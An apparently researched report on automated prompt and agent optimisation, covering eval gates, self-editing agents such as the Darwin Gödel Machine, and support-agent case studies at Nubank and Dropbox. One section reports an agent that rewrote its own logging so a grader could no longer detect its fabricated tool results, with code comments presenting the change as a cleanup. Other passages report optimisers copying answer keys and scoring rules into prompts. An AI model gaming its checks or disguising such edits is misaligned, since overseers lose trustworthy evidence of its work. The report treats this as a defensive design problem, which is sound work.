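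Optimising a prompt sometimes adds nothing. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) compared plain and optimised prompts on six datasets with 200 test items each. The plain prompts averaged 74.5% and the optimised ones between 74.0% and 74.3%. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the edits and did the tasks, so a stronger optimiser might have done better. Yang and Li found no significant gain from four kinds of optimiser on qwen3.8-flash, a strong reasoning model, though many of their tests had only 20 held-out items.

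They did see a large gain when GEPA wrote a financial-analysis prompt for GPT-6. They report a gain of 0.14, but the two scores they print differ by 0.19. By their estimate, about a quarter of the reported gain came from the optimiser working out the grader's scoring rules and writing them into the prompt.

Choosing the best of many candidates can also produce an apparent gain by luck. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured this for prompts that detect toxic comments, using accuracy on whichever identity group the model handled worst. The best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, but by resampling their data, they estimated that the best of 36 would gain 2.7 points on average even if none were better than the original. On a second benchmark, the best gain was 3.8 points against 1.4 expected from luck, so the check does let real improvements through.

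A held-out test usually comes from the same source as the training examples, and users may ask for something different. *TextReg* (2026) describes prompts that hold up on such a test but do worse on harder or related tasks. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tried six optimisers on eight models. After optimisation, four of the models solved significantly more unseen chess puzzles, by up to 7.57 percentage points, but when three of these improved models played against a chess engine, their moves were not significantly better than before.

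### Whether gains carry over to another model

Teams often keep a prompt when they switch models. Lesort and colleagues tested this by giving each model prompts that an optimiser had tuned for other models. Across 49 such pairings, the prompt helped in 31, hurt in 16 and made no difference in two. A prompt tuned for one of the weakest models improved all seven others. The prompt that most improved its own model made five of the other seven worse.

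Marchenko and Somov reported four prompts with significant gains for the group that had started out worst. None of the gains carried over to either of two other models, and three of the eight results for the four prompts on those models were significant losses.

The rest of the evidence is also mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an average loss of 1.4% when prompts moved between models. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a grammar-correction prompt tuned for a Gemini model cut the score of the much smaller Qwen3-8B from 50.74 to 23.64. By contrast, *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) found that prompts tuned on other vision models scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a rival optimiser's prompt tuned on the target model itself. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found that transferred prompts usually helped the new model, but less than they had helped the original one.

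An approved prompt therefore needs testing again when the model changes, even if nobody has edited the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) describes a newer Gemini model that scored better overall with the same prompt but got 5.7% of the items wrong that its predecessor had got right. Teams can't easily guess which items to recheck, since *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single warning sign that worked across tasks.

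### What to show beside the diff

Software can gather most of the evidence a reviewer needs, and much of it requires no new model runs.

| Evidence beside the diff | What software can do alone | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new prompts on the same held-out items, run several times | Count R and G and separate likely regressions from noise | Decide whether the held-out items resemble real use |
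| The regressed items, with old and new answers | List and group them | Judge how serious each one is and whether the expected answer is right |
| Number of prompts tried | Estimate the gain that luck alone would produce | Little |
| Text copied from examples | Find exact matches | Spot paraphrased examples and scoring rules |
| Results on any other model the team may use | Run the test and block a release that fails | Decide which models matter |

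Some optimisers already do part of this. The rules for one, printed in *Simplicity is Enough* (2026), include a warning that differences under about five points may be noise on fewer than 100 examples, and a ban on putting test cases in the prompt. Mitra and Mahmud searched their final prompts for eight-word sequences from the benchmarks and found matches in three of the 19, all of them generic phrases. They note that this search would miss a paraphrase.

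Lu and colleagues built a more complete eval gate. It uses one set of examples to propose edits, another to accept or reject them, and, where there is enough data, a third to choose the final prompt. It rejects prompts that copy answers, and it accepts an edit only if the fixes outnumber the regressions by a set margin.

That gate still adds one point for each fix and subtracts one for each regression, so it would give the two edits in the 50-case example the same score. A team could set a stricter rule, such as blocking any edit that breaks a case on a protected list. Software can enforce the list, but someone has to decide what belongs on it. For a support agent, a team might accept nine clumsier greetings in exchange for twelve correct answers, but reject the same gain if it came with one wrongly refused refund.

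None of these checks covers cases missing from the tests. Anthropic had to withdraw a line from the prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, after the line had passed the company's evals.

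## Agents that edit their own tools and code

A new prompt changes how an agent uses its existing tools, but an edit to its tools or code can also change what the agent can do. Such an edit might add a way to issue refunds or remove a limit on their size. It might even alter the records that graders read, changing the agent's score without changing its work.

### Rewriting tool descriptions

Editing a tool's description is a small first step beyond editing the prompt, because it changes only text and leaves the tool itself alone. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents — with agents* describes how staff pasted transcripts of test runs into Claude Code, which then revised the company's internal tools and their descriptions. On held-out tests of its Slack and Asana tools, Anthropic found improvements even over versions written by its own researchers. The article charts these gains but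 does not discuss their size. Staff also noticed that Claude kept adding "2025" to its web searches, which skewed the results, and fixed this by improving the tool's description.

The Microsoft study *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues, 2026) examined a workplace chat agent that chooses among nine skills, such as finding a colleague or scheduling a meeting. The researchers replaced one hand-tuned skill description at a time with an automated one and ran 372 test queries. They measured the choice of skill by F1, which falls both when the agent misses the right skill and when it picks a wrong one. The automated descriptions averaged 79.2% and the hand-tuned ones 79.4%, a difference well within the noise. Five automated descriptions did better than the hand-tuned ones and four did worse, by at most 1.7 points.

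The automated pipeline took 3.8 minutes for a skill that had taken a specialist two hours. That timing comes from one skill, but the method would be worth using even if it typically saved much less time. However, when two skills were meant to handle some of the same requests, rewording could not separate them, and someone had to reconsider how the agent divided the work.

Rewritten tool descriptions can also do harm. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to fill in missing details in the descriptions of MCP tools. MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They tested four models on six kinds of task. The success rate rose in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and task and fell in four. They report a median gain of 5.85 percentage points, but the median of the 23 results they print is 2.57 (one combination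 could not run). Agents also took a median of 67% more steps, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

The four losses are less alarming than they look, since three of them, judging by the percentages, amount to a single task each. In the fourth, GLM-4.5, an open model, completed 15 of 55 web-search tasks with the original descriptions and 10 with the new ones. The original score comes from an earlier study that Hasan and colleagues did not rerun, so different conditions could explain part of the drop.

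Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a stronger reason for caution in *DOCSCHISEL*. They measured how adding or removing one type of information at a time affected an agent's success at data analysis. For 12 of the 17 types, the direction of the effect differed among three models. Removing the labels that mark some inputs as optional hurt GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate by 7.5 points, which a reviewer would be unlikely to predict from a diff.

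The DocsChisel optimiser reruns the agent after every rewrite of a description and lists the tasks that used to work and now fail. It uses this list to guide the next rewrite, but it accepts a description despite regressions if the overall validation score is at least as high as the original's. An edit that fixes twelve cases and breaks nine would therefore pass. On held-out queries, success rates rose by an average of 96% relative to the original descriptions.

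### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent that can fix other people's software can also edit its own code. Much of the later work on self-editing agents builds on the system described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible for most real changes, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead.

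The starting agent combines Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The language model stays fixed, but the agent can change its own code. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A fixed procedure analyses logs of the agent's past tests and proposes one new feature, which the agent writes into a copy of its own code. The new version then attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and in one of the two main experiments the strongest versions attempt 200 in total. Every version that runs and can still edit code joins the archive.

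This rule is looser than an eval gate, since a version can join with a lower score than its parent. Keeping bad versions is acceptable in a search as long as nobody relies on them, and here it helped. The best agent's line of descent included two such drops, so a gate that rejected every drop would have cut it off.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose 16.5 points, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gain was 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search, so some of the improvement was specific to those tasks.

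Much of the improvement was general, however. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had not seen during the search. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same agent solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. An engineer would gladly have approved many of the changes. For example, the starting agent had to overwrite a whole file to edit it, but one later version gained a tool that replaces a specific passage and makes no change if the passage occurs more than once.

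No person approved the individual changes. Zhang and colleagues monitored the runs, kept a record of every version and confined the agents to sandboxes, isolated environments where code cannot affect other systems. They did not deploy any of the resulting agents.

### A perfect score for the wrong reason

Zhang and colleagues also had the system work on a fault in the model itself. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out the results of a tool it had never run. The researchers scored each version of the system with an automatic check of its logs.

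One version earned a perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes, but it hadn't fixed the fault. The agent had altered its logging so that the check could no longer detect the problem. Another version made real progress and scored 1.67. A system that released the highest-scoring version would have chosen the first one.

The summariser whose prompt banned summarising had drifted towards what its graders rewarded. This agent instead changed the evidence its grader received, which is harder to notice because every later score is unreliable.

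The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent and told it not to change the parts of the log that the check relied on. They saw this kind of cheating less often when the code was hidden, but the agent could still interfere with the check because its own code wrote the logs.

A human reviewer might have caught the change, but only if they knew what the check was meant to detect. Comments in the new code described the change as a more structured way to record the same information. An engineer who believed the comments could easily have approved it as a cleanup.

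### What newer systems have achieved

Successors published in 2026 score much higher, partly because they use better models. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from several past attempts at once and can compare an agent's attempt at a task with one by an agent from another line of descent. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports scores of 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot. Its system ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a far newer model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores alone don't show how much the new editing method contributed.

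In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), some of the original researchers let agents rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, which had been fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, the gains were similar to the original system's. The benefit was clearer outside programming. When the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the new system reached a median accuracy of 71% on unseen papers, while the original system scored zero. A version of the original that people had adapted to the task scored 59%, but the difference between 71% and 59% was not statistically significant. Part of the new system's gain came from fixing a formatting problem, since the starting agent had scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format.

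Even in that system, the agents could not edit the evaluation. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes a less strict design, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewing agent evolves along with the coding agent. The reviewer gives early feedback on each Polyglot task, but the full Polyglot evaluation still follows, which should limit the damage if the reviewer becomes too lenient.

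### Keeping the evals out of the agent's reach

The main safeguard is to set the evals, metrics and permissions before the editing agent starts, and to keep them where it cannot change them. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes such a procedure. The Oracle team used an agent to improve the prompts of three guardrails, automated checks that look for attacks or unauthorised actions while other agents work.

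Each run starts from a specification file that sets the goal, the development data, the eval commands and the parts the agent may modify. The agent studies earlier failures, forms a hypothesis about the cause, edits a permitted part and runs the fixed evals. It then accepts or rejects the new version under rules set in advance and records the result. The procedure has no step where a person approves each prompt.

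The goal was to raise balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

balanced accuracy = (share of attacks caught + share of harmless events allowed) / 2

The guardrail also had to keep false alarms to at most 1% of harmless events. Suppose one candidate catches 99% of attacks but raises false alarms on 5% of harmless events, for a balanced accuracy of (0.99 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.97. Another catches 90% of attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless events, for a balanced accuracy of (0.90 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.945. The first candidate scores higher but exceeds the false alarm limit, so it can't be used. If the agent could edit the limit, it could raise its score by allowing 5% false alarms, which would block more of users' legitimate work.

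Kachuee and colleagues developed the prompts on 2,200 examples from datasets they kept out of the final tests. The finished system, which also has other defences, cut successful attacks by 71.5% to 86.3%, depending on the model it protected. This is good evidence for the system as a whole, but it doesn't measure the value of preventing the agent from changing its evals, because they didn't test a version in which it could.

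The logging episode suggests two additions. First, the protected area should include whatever produces the evidence, so the sandbox, not the agent's code, should record tool calls. Second, software should enforce the boundary, as AWS advises for approval steps, because the agent that altered its logs had been instructed not to. Permissions should also be enforced outside the agent. For example, a refund limit should be set in the payment system, because an edit could remove one set in the agent's prompt. It would also be safer for separate software to apply the acceptance rules, which the editing agent applies itself in Oracle's procedure.

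### Which edits need a person's approval

Having an engineer approve every edit during a search would be slow and mostly pointless. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds in each main experiment and 150 in the experiment on invented tool results. A bad version in a sandbox wastes computing time but doesn't reach customers, so the important decision is which version leaves the sandbox.

LithosAI's *Autonomous Agent Learning in Production* (2026) describes an optimiser that tries edits to an agent's prompts, tools, code and choice of models without human approval. Each session uses a fixed set of recent requests and a fixed scoring guide. A person then chooses which version goes live from a short list of versions with different trade-offs between success rate and cost. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, success rose from 64.0% to 80.1% while the cost per task fell from $1.31 to $0.53.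 The gain on new tasks may be smaller, since these figures come from a single search and the same tasks that guided it.

It is harder to say whether a person must approve every released edit, and none of these studies compares the alternatives directly. When an edit only rewords the description of a harmless tool, a team probably learns more from a held-out test than from reading the diff. The Microsoft team's automated descriptions matched the hand-tuned ones, and the DocsChisel experiments found effects that nobody could have seen in the wording. A team could reasonably release such edits once they pass an eval gate, with occasional spot checks.

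A person needs to review edits to permissions, monitoring or evals. An eval can't be used to check a change that loosens it, because the looser version gives a higher score. Removing a permission check might not affect the score if no test case attempts the forbidden action.

Selective approval is difficult because these edits are hard to recognise. The change that defeated the log check was in the agent's main program file, among ordinary code. A rule that required approval only for changes to eval files would have let it through. Before relying on such a rule, a team needs to move its logging, permissions and evals into separate files or services that the agent cannot write to, so that any change to them has to go through a person. Until then, it is safer to have an engineer review every code edit before release.

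Some edits should require approval even though they touch none of these protected parts. An agent with permission to issue single refunds could write a tool that issues hundreds in a row without changing its list of permissions. Teams should therefore require sign-off for any new tool that can move money, delete data or contact people outside the company.

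## Nubank's support agents: what was optimised automatically and what experts decided

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 100 million customers, used an optimiser on the prompt of an LLM judge and left the prompts of its customer-support agents to people. This might seem risky, because a faulty judge misdirects every later edit. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five of these agents, which handle card deliveries, overdue debts, credit limits, card management and questions about the bank's products.

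### Who edited what

Nubank splits each agent's text into modules with separate version numbers. The instructions set the agent's role, tone and limits. The routines are the bank's written procedures for human staff, turned into steps for the agent. Other modules hold reply templates and tool descriptions.

Domain experts revise these modules. If a judge reports that the card-delivery agent skipped address verification, the team finds the responsible module, fixes it and runs the evals again. A version goes live only if its scores hold steady or improve. Gupta and colleagues also say that changing one step of a routine doesn't require retesting the whole prompt. That seems optimistic, because the model processes all the modules together.

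Some fixes required changes outside the prompt. The card-delivery agent originally had to check a card's status, verify the address and order a replacement, and the model often got the order wrong. Engineers combined the three steps into one tool that always runs them in sequence, as Gupta and Braithwaite explain on Nubank's engineering blog. An optimiser that could edit only the prompt would have had to keep rewording the instructions.

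### Where the optimiser beat the handwritten prompt

The card-delivery agent has five judges, each of which passes or fails a conversation on one criterion. To build them, three operations analysts labelled past conversations and wrote down their reasons, and the majority label counted as correct. GEPA then rewrote the judge prompts, using the analysts' reasons as part of its feedback. GPT-4.1 Mini judged the conversations, and GPT-5.1 reflected on its errors. The team held out 30% of the conversations for testing.

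| What the judge checks | Labelled conversations | Always guessing the commoner class | Handwritten prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card reissue failures | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Collecting the delivery address | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Checking delivery data | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Concise replies | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

Gupta and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the fifth judge, which checks whether the agent resolved the case completely.

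On the address task, the handwritten prompt did worse than no judgement. It was about 12 lines long and failed agents for not collecting an address even when the customer only wanted to track a card or had confirmed the address on file. GEPA's version has about 80 lines. It makes the judge check whether the customer needs a new card, whether the bank will post one and whether it is going to a new address before assessing how the agent collected the details.

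However, the test set for this task had only 27 conversations, 30 per cent of the 90 available. Always guessing the more common class would get 21 right, compared with 24 for the optimised prompt and about 19 for the handwritten one. The paper reports a margin of error of zero for the optimised prompt, but that covers only variation between repeated runs, not variation from which 27 conversations ended up in the test.

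The delivery-data result is better evidence, because a gain of 15 points on about 245 test conversations means roughly 37 more correct verdicts. The optimised judge is still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The comparison also favours the optimiser, because the handwritten prompts were deliberately brief and did not include the analysts' reasons. GEPA clearly improved on a quick first draft, but an expert who had studied the same labels and reasons might have improved on that draft too.

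Dropbox had similar success with a judge that rates how relevant a document is to a search. *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) reports that an optimised prompt cut the judge's error against human ratings by 45% on a cheaper model. The handwritten prompt had been tuned for a different model, which probably made it easier to beat. In early experiments the optimiser copied usernames and phrases from the examples into the prompt, and sometimes changed the rating scale from 1–5 to 1–3 or 1–4. Engineers added rules against both. They restricted the optimiser more tightly for the judge already in production, letting it choose only from one-line instructions that staff had drawn from people's explanations of the judge's mistakes.

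### When judge models agree with each other

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether different models would give the same verdicts with the same judge prompt. They measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each pass 80 of 100 conversations and give the same verdict on 80. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which is much weaker agreement than the 80% figure suggests.

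On the card-reissue task, agreement (kappa) between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini rose from 0 with the handwritten prompt to 0.745 with the optimised one. GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.950. Gupta and colleagues describe such judges as stable across vendors, but all seven models they list are OpenAI's.

The starting value of 0 is hard to reconcile with the table. The reported explanation is that GPT-4.1 Mini had given every conversation the same verdict. On a test set split almost evenly, such a judge would be right about half the time, but the table lists 77.8%. One of the two results probably comes from a different run or task.

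Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right, since models that follow the same 80 lines of instructions will share any mistake in them. Models can share mistakes even without such detailed instructions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

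Comparing a judge with human labels is more informative, and GEPA's results vary widely on that measure. *SPEAR* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GEPA's prompts for three judges for a LinkedIn hiring assistant reached average kappas of 0.26, 0.46 and 0.87 against human labels. The paper presents a rival optimiser, but the spread is a good reason for a team to check each judge separately.

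### Live results and the staged rollout

Nubank used a staged rollout for the card-delivery agent. Each new version first went to 1% of traffic as a canary release, and the team increased the share while watching the live figures.

One of those figures is the transactional net promoter score, from a survey sent right after the conversation. It is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not. The other is the self-service rate, the share of cases resolved without a human agent. The last column of the table compares each agent's satisfaction score with that of Nubank's expert human agents.

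| Agent | Change in satisfaction (points) | Change in self-service (points) | Satisfaction relative to human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Product explainer | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limit | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

AI satisfaction scores and self-service both rose for four of the five Nubank agents. Gupta and colleagues attribute the exception to temporary request failures. A company can also raise its AI satisfaction score by passing difficult customers to people, but that would normally reduce self-service.

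Better prompts explain only part of these large gains. The first card-delivery agent could do little more than search help articles and transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could track a card and order a new one, which is what many of these customers wanted.

Live tests are better at detecting common problems than rare ones. A follow-up paper, *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), compared the card-management agent with its card-delivery predecessor on about 27,800 sessions, only about 2,000 of which produced a survey response. A serious fault that affects one session in 5,000 would have occurred five or six times in such a test, too few to noticeably change either average.

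In the follow-up, two manual revisions made the card-management agent worse, which is a reason not to rely on expert judgement alone. Before going live, the team tested versions of the agent on simulated customers and had an LLM judge count unnecessary transfers to human staff. The first version failed 22.4% of the time, and a manual revision of its prompt and tool rules raised that to 34.0%. The team then tried a different architecture, which failed 28.8% of the time, and a manual revision of that version also raised the rate to 34.0%. Sign-off by the people who wrote these revisions would probably not have stopped them, since they presumably expected the changes to help. The offline test revealed the problem, and a later version brought the rate down to 16.0%.

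### Whether offline scores predict live results

An eval gate can't replace an approver if offline scores don't predict customer outcomes, however accurate its judges are on single conversations. The link between those scores and outcomes is therefore the most important part of Nubank's evidence for anyone who wants to drop sign-off.

Gupta and colleagues plot judge failures against live satisfaction for versions V0 to V10 of the card-delivery agent. V8 and V10 had 20 to 25 points fewer failures than V0 and the largest gains in satisfaction, while V6 barely improved on either measure. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient.

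The pattern is encouraging, but 11 versions are not many. New tools could also have improved both measures, in which case the plot is weak evidence about changes in wording. Because the team used judge scores to drop unpromising versions, the plot may lack versions that scored badly but would have served customers well.

The relationship between judge failures and satisfaction also differs from agent to agent, so a threshold that suits one could be badly wrong for another. Satisfaction with the debt-management agent rose 40 points, while its judge failures fell only 3.5 points. Satisfaction with the credit-limit agent rose 4.5 points, although failures on two of its judges fell by 15.0 and 11.3 points.

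Experts wrote these versions. Offline scores may predict live results less well for automated edits than they did for these, because an optimiser selects edits that raise the judge's score.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) argues that an eval gate can replace live tests only if gains on the eval have predicted gains with users across many comparable past changes. In its example of a support agent, eval gains explain 60% of the variation in live gains, a fairly strong relationship. If the team accepts at most a 10% risk of error on each decision, the gate can release 14% of changes and reject 6%. The other 80% still need a live test.

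The changes must also be of the same kind. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes that show a strong correlation when combined, even though eval gains predict nothing within either group. Nubank's mixture of new tools and new wording could have a similar effect. A judge may also treat the old and new versions differently, which adding more test cases doesn't correct. In one of his examples, the judge is three percentage points less likely to recognise a good answer from the new version, so a real improvement of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25.

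Once a gate releases changes without live tests, the team can no longer check whether its predictions are correct. Schultzberg proposes live-testing a random share of the approved changes.

Passing both offline and live tests may not be enough. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two candidate models that met the team's criteria in both, but further testing showed that they made suggestions too often, put code in the wrong place and duplicated existing code. The team then added evals for these faults. These were new models, not edited prompts, but evals used to approve prompt edits can miss faults in the same way.

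### How much the experts' review was worth

Nubank's results don't measure what expert review added, because the study had no comparison arm in which customer-facing prompts rewritten by an optimiser were released without review.

Gupta and Braithwaite are much more confident about automation than the paper's method suggests. They call people "fundamentally bad at writing prompts for production" and recommend that people set the goal, label 50 to 100 traces and leave the wording to an optimiser. The address judge supports their view, but a judge prompt is easier to optimise than an agent's prompt because each verdict can be compared directly with a label.

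The optimiser also depended on human judgement from the start. Under GEPA's address prompt, a flat number or a landmark counts as a useful extra detail, but "residential" or "commercial" does not. Rules like this probably came from the analysts' written reasons. Without people in the process, such rules would need another source. People's criteria can also change as they read more outputs.

Dropbox took a step that Nubank's study left out by having an optimiser, GEPA, rewrite its chat agent's system prompt. It first calibrated its judges on human labels, then tested each candidate prompt on past internal chats. In *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*, Jumani and Meyerzon (2026) report 26% fewer incomplete answers and 13% fewer answers that missed a key part of the request. GEPA produced six candidates in two weeks, compared with five manual changes in the previous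 month.

Dropbox limited most edits to small additions or changes and automatically checked the prompt's structure, completeness and size. Jumani and Meyerzon do not say whether a person approved the winning prompt, and they do not compare it with one that experts revised using the same feedback. Dropbox also measures answer quality with LLM judges, so some of the gain may reflect a better fit to the judges rather than better answers. Still, the case suggests that an optimiser can improve a working agent's prompt when people have first checked the judges that guide the optimiser.

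## A financial analyst agent: judgements the pipeline had to get from people

Nubank's judges improved because analysts had labelled conversations and written down their reasons. OpenAI's worked example of an agent improvement loop also relies on reviewers' comments. The example includes the agent's source files, so readers can check what those comments added.

The agent in the example helps an investor decide whether to buy FictionalCorp XYZ, an invented software company. It runs on GPT-5.5, reads spreadsheets, board slides, contracts and security notes, and answers questions with citations. OpenAI ran it on five questions and attached a reviewer's comment to each answer. A language model turned the answers and comments into evals. HALO, a program that reads traces and ranks changes to an agent's harness, then wrote proposals for Codex to implement.

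### What the reviewer contributed

The files contain three figures for annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the company's subscriptions. The board uses $43.0 million, the sales operations team $40.8 million and the finance team $36.9 million. The board's figure includes contracts that had not started and usage charges that finance does not count as recurring. The reviewer wants the agent to rely on finance's figure but still show the disagreement.

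The reviewer also wants related customers counted as one. Northstar Bank and Northstar Capital Markets have the same parent company and pay $7.8 million and $4.6 million a year. Northstar Bank alone provides 21% of ARR, but the two together provide 34%, so losing the parent would hurt much more than you would expect from a list of individual customers.

The last of these judgements concerns net revenue retention, which measures how much a company's existing customers now pay compared with a year earlier. The sales team estimates 122%, but that figure leaves out some Northstar business that shrank and a customer that left. The reviewer wants the agent to refuse to treat the estimate as an official figure.

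Here a script simulates an expert's review by attaching a prepared comment to each question, though an experienced analyst might well make the same comments. The files already contained most of the answers.

| Question | What the reviewer wants | What the files already contained |
|---|---|---|
| Financing risk | Mention the 11 months of cash left and "rising burn" | 11 months of cash and spending of $2.9 million a month, with no earlier figure for comparison |
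| Revenue quality | Use finance's ARR and keep the conflict visible | A note that finance treats its own schedule as the controlling one |
| Customer concentration | Combine customers with the same parent | A customer hierarchy with Northstar's combined total |
| Security readiness | Distinguish two stages of a security audit, SOC 2 Type I and Type II | A note that Type I is complete and Type II is in progress |
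| Unsupported metrics | Refuse official figures for retention and for the time needed to recover sales costs | Labels marking the first as unvalidated and the second as not provided |

The agent's original prompt also included instructions to prefer spreadsheets to narrative documents, state conflicts openly and admit when evidence was missing. The agent's first answers, written before any feedback, passed all five of the resulting evals.

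People supplied these judgements mostly in advance. In the story, the finance team recorded which revenue figure was authoritative, and the developers wrote the rule about spreadsheets. The story is therefore better evidence for writing these judgements down than for having someone review the output afterwards.

One of the reviewer's comments was also wrong. It said that cash burn, the amount the company spends beyond its income, was rising, but nothing in the files shows this. The model that wrote the evals copied the claim into the expected answer, which describes burn as "material/rising". The agent could now gain credit for making an unsupported claim, even though it has strict instructions never to do so.

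### Whether "canonical facts" would improve the agent

HALO's top proposal is a "fact ledger" with checklists. It would record "canonical facts and source-of-truth rules" about revenue, cash, customer concentration, unsupported metrics and the security audit.

An engineer should ask which parts of this would help with another company. A rule to combine customers with the same parent before measuring concentration would be useful in almost any acquisition, but the fact that Northstar pays $12.4 million is useful only in this one. If Codex wrote that number into the harness, the agent would do better on the five test questions without getting better at analyzing other companies. The answer key that GEPA wrote into a research agent's prompt had the same weakness.

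Stored facts also go out of date. A company with 11 months of cash in December has about 10 in January, and the auditors could finish the Type II report at any time.

A ledger could still be useful to a team that spends months on one deal. It would belong with that company's files, with a date and source for each entry, so that it isn't carried over to the next deal. The published summary of HALO's proposal doesn't specify where the ledger would go, so an engineer would have to decide before approving the change.

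The most direct check is to run the edited agent on a different company, preferably one where the obvious rule fails because the finance spreadsheet is out of date. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, uses similar held-out tests in its own optimisation loop. Trivedy reports in *Better Harness* that the company added these tests and human review because automated editing tends to overfit to visible evals. On 14 held-out tests, the optimised harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 9 passes to 13 and the open model GLM-5 from 7 to 13.

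The sample is small and the held-out tests cover the same skills as the visible ones, but the instructions behind these gains are general. One is not to ask for details the user has already supplied. Reviewers at LangChain often find other instructions that fit only the visible tests. According to Trivedy, these mostly waste tokens and do little harm to performance on new cases.

### A revenue figure that does not add up

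The ledger would probably also preserve an error. Finance's schedule starts with the year's opening ARR, adds revenue from new customers and expanded contracts, and subtracts revenue lost to reduced contracts and cancellations. In millions of dollars:

21.58 + 8.1 + 3.2 − 1.1 − 2.7 = 29.08

The schedule shows 36.9, which is 7.82 more. The monthly spreadsheet has the same problem. ARR rises by 1.70 from January to February, but February's new and expanded business minus cancellations is only 0.76.

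The total may still be right and the components incomplete. Growth from 21.58 to 36.9 is 71%, which matches the growth rate in the board slides, while the board's own figure of 43.0 would mean growth of 99%. Since the company is fictional, the most likely explanation is an error in the sample data. A real buyer would have to ask the finance team.

Until someone does, 36.9 should not be a canonical fact. Other answers depend on it too. If ARR were 29.08, Northstar would provide 43% of it instead of 34%.

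The gap between the board's figure and finance's has a similar problem. Subtracting the contracts that had not started ($2.8 million) and the usage charges ($1.1 million) from $43.0 million leaves $39.1 million, so another $2.2 million is unexplained. In its answer about financing risk, however, the agent attributes the whole difference to those two items. The reviewer had warned against silently reconciling the figures, but only in a comment on a different question, so the eval for this answer did not check for it.

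This example weakens the case for human feedback, because the simulated reviewer endorsed finance's figure without noticing that the schedule didn't add up. A few lines of code would have found the error. HALO's report recommends tests of "calculation correctness", though the published excerpt does not mention this error. Its second proposal, also sound, is for the agent's citation checker to verify that a cited file supports the claim. The checker currently confirms only that the file exists.

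### Why five passes out of five proved little

A model wrote the five evals after reading the agent's answers and the feedback on them. The eval tool then graded those same saved answers, and all five passed. The result confirms that the answers fit tests based partly on them, but it cannot show that HALO's changes help, because nobody had made the changes yet.

OpenAI explains that testing a revised agent requires a new run, and recommends that experts check whether the generated evals are accurate and representative. An agent that had memorised the ledger would still score well on a new run of the same five questions.

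*AI Evals*, a guide by the consultant Hamel Husain and the researcher Shreya Shankar, says that tests with a perfect pass rate are probably too easy and that a rate of 70% might be more informative. This advice suits tests meant to find weaknesses. Tests that guard against regressions should normally pass every time, and HALO recommends keeping these five for that purpose.

### The argument for human judgement, step by step

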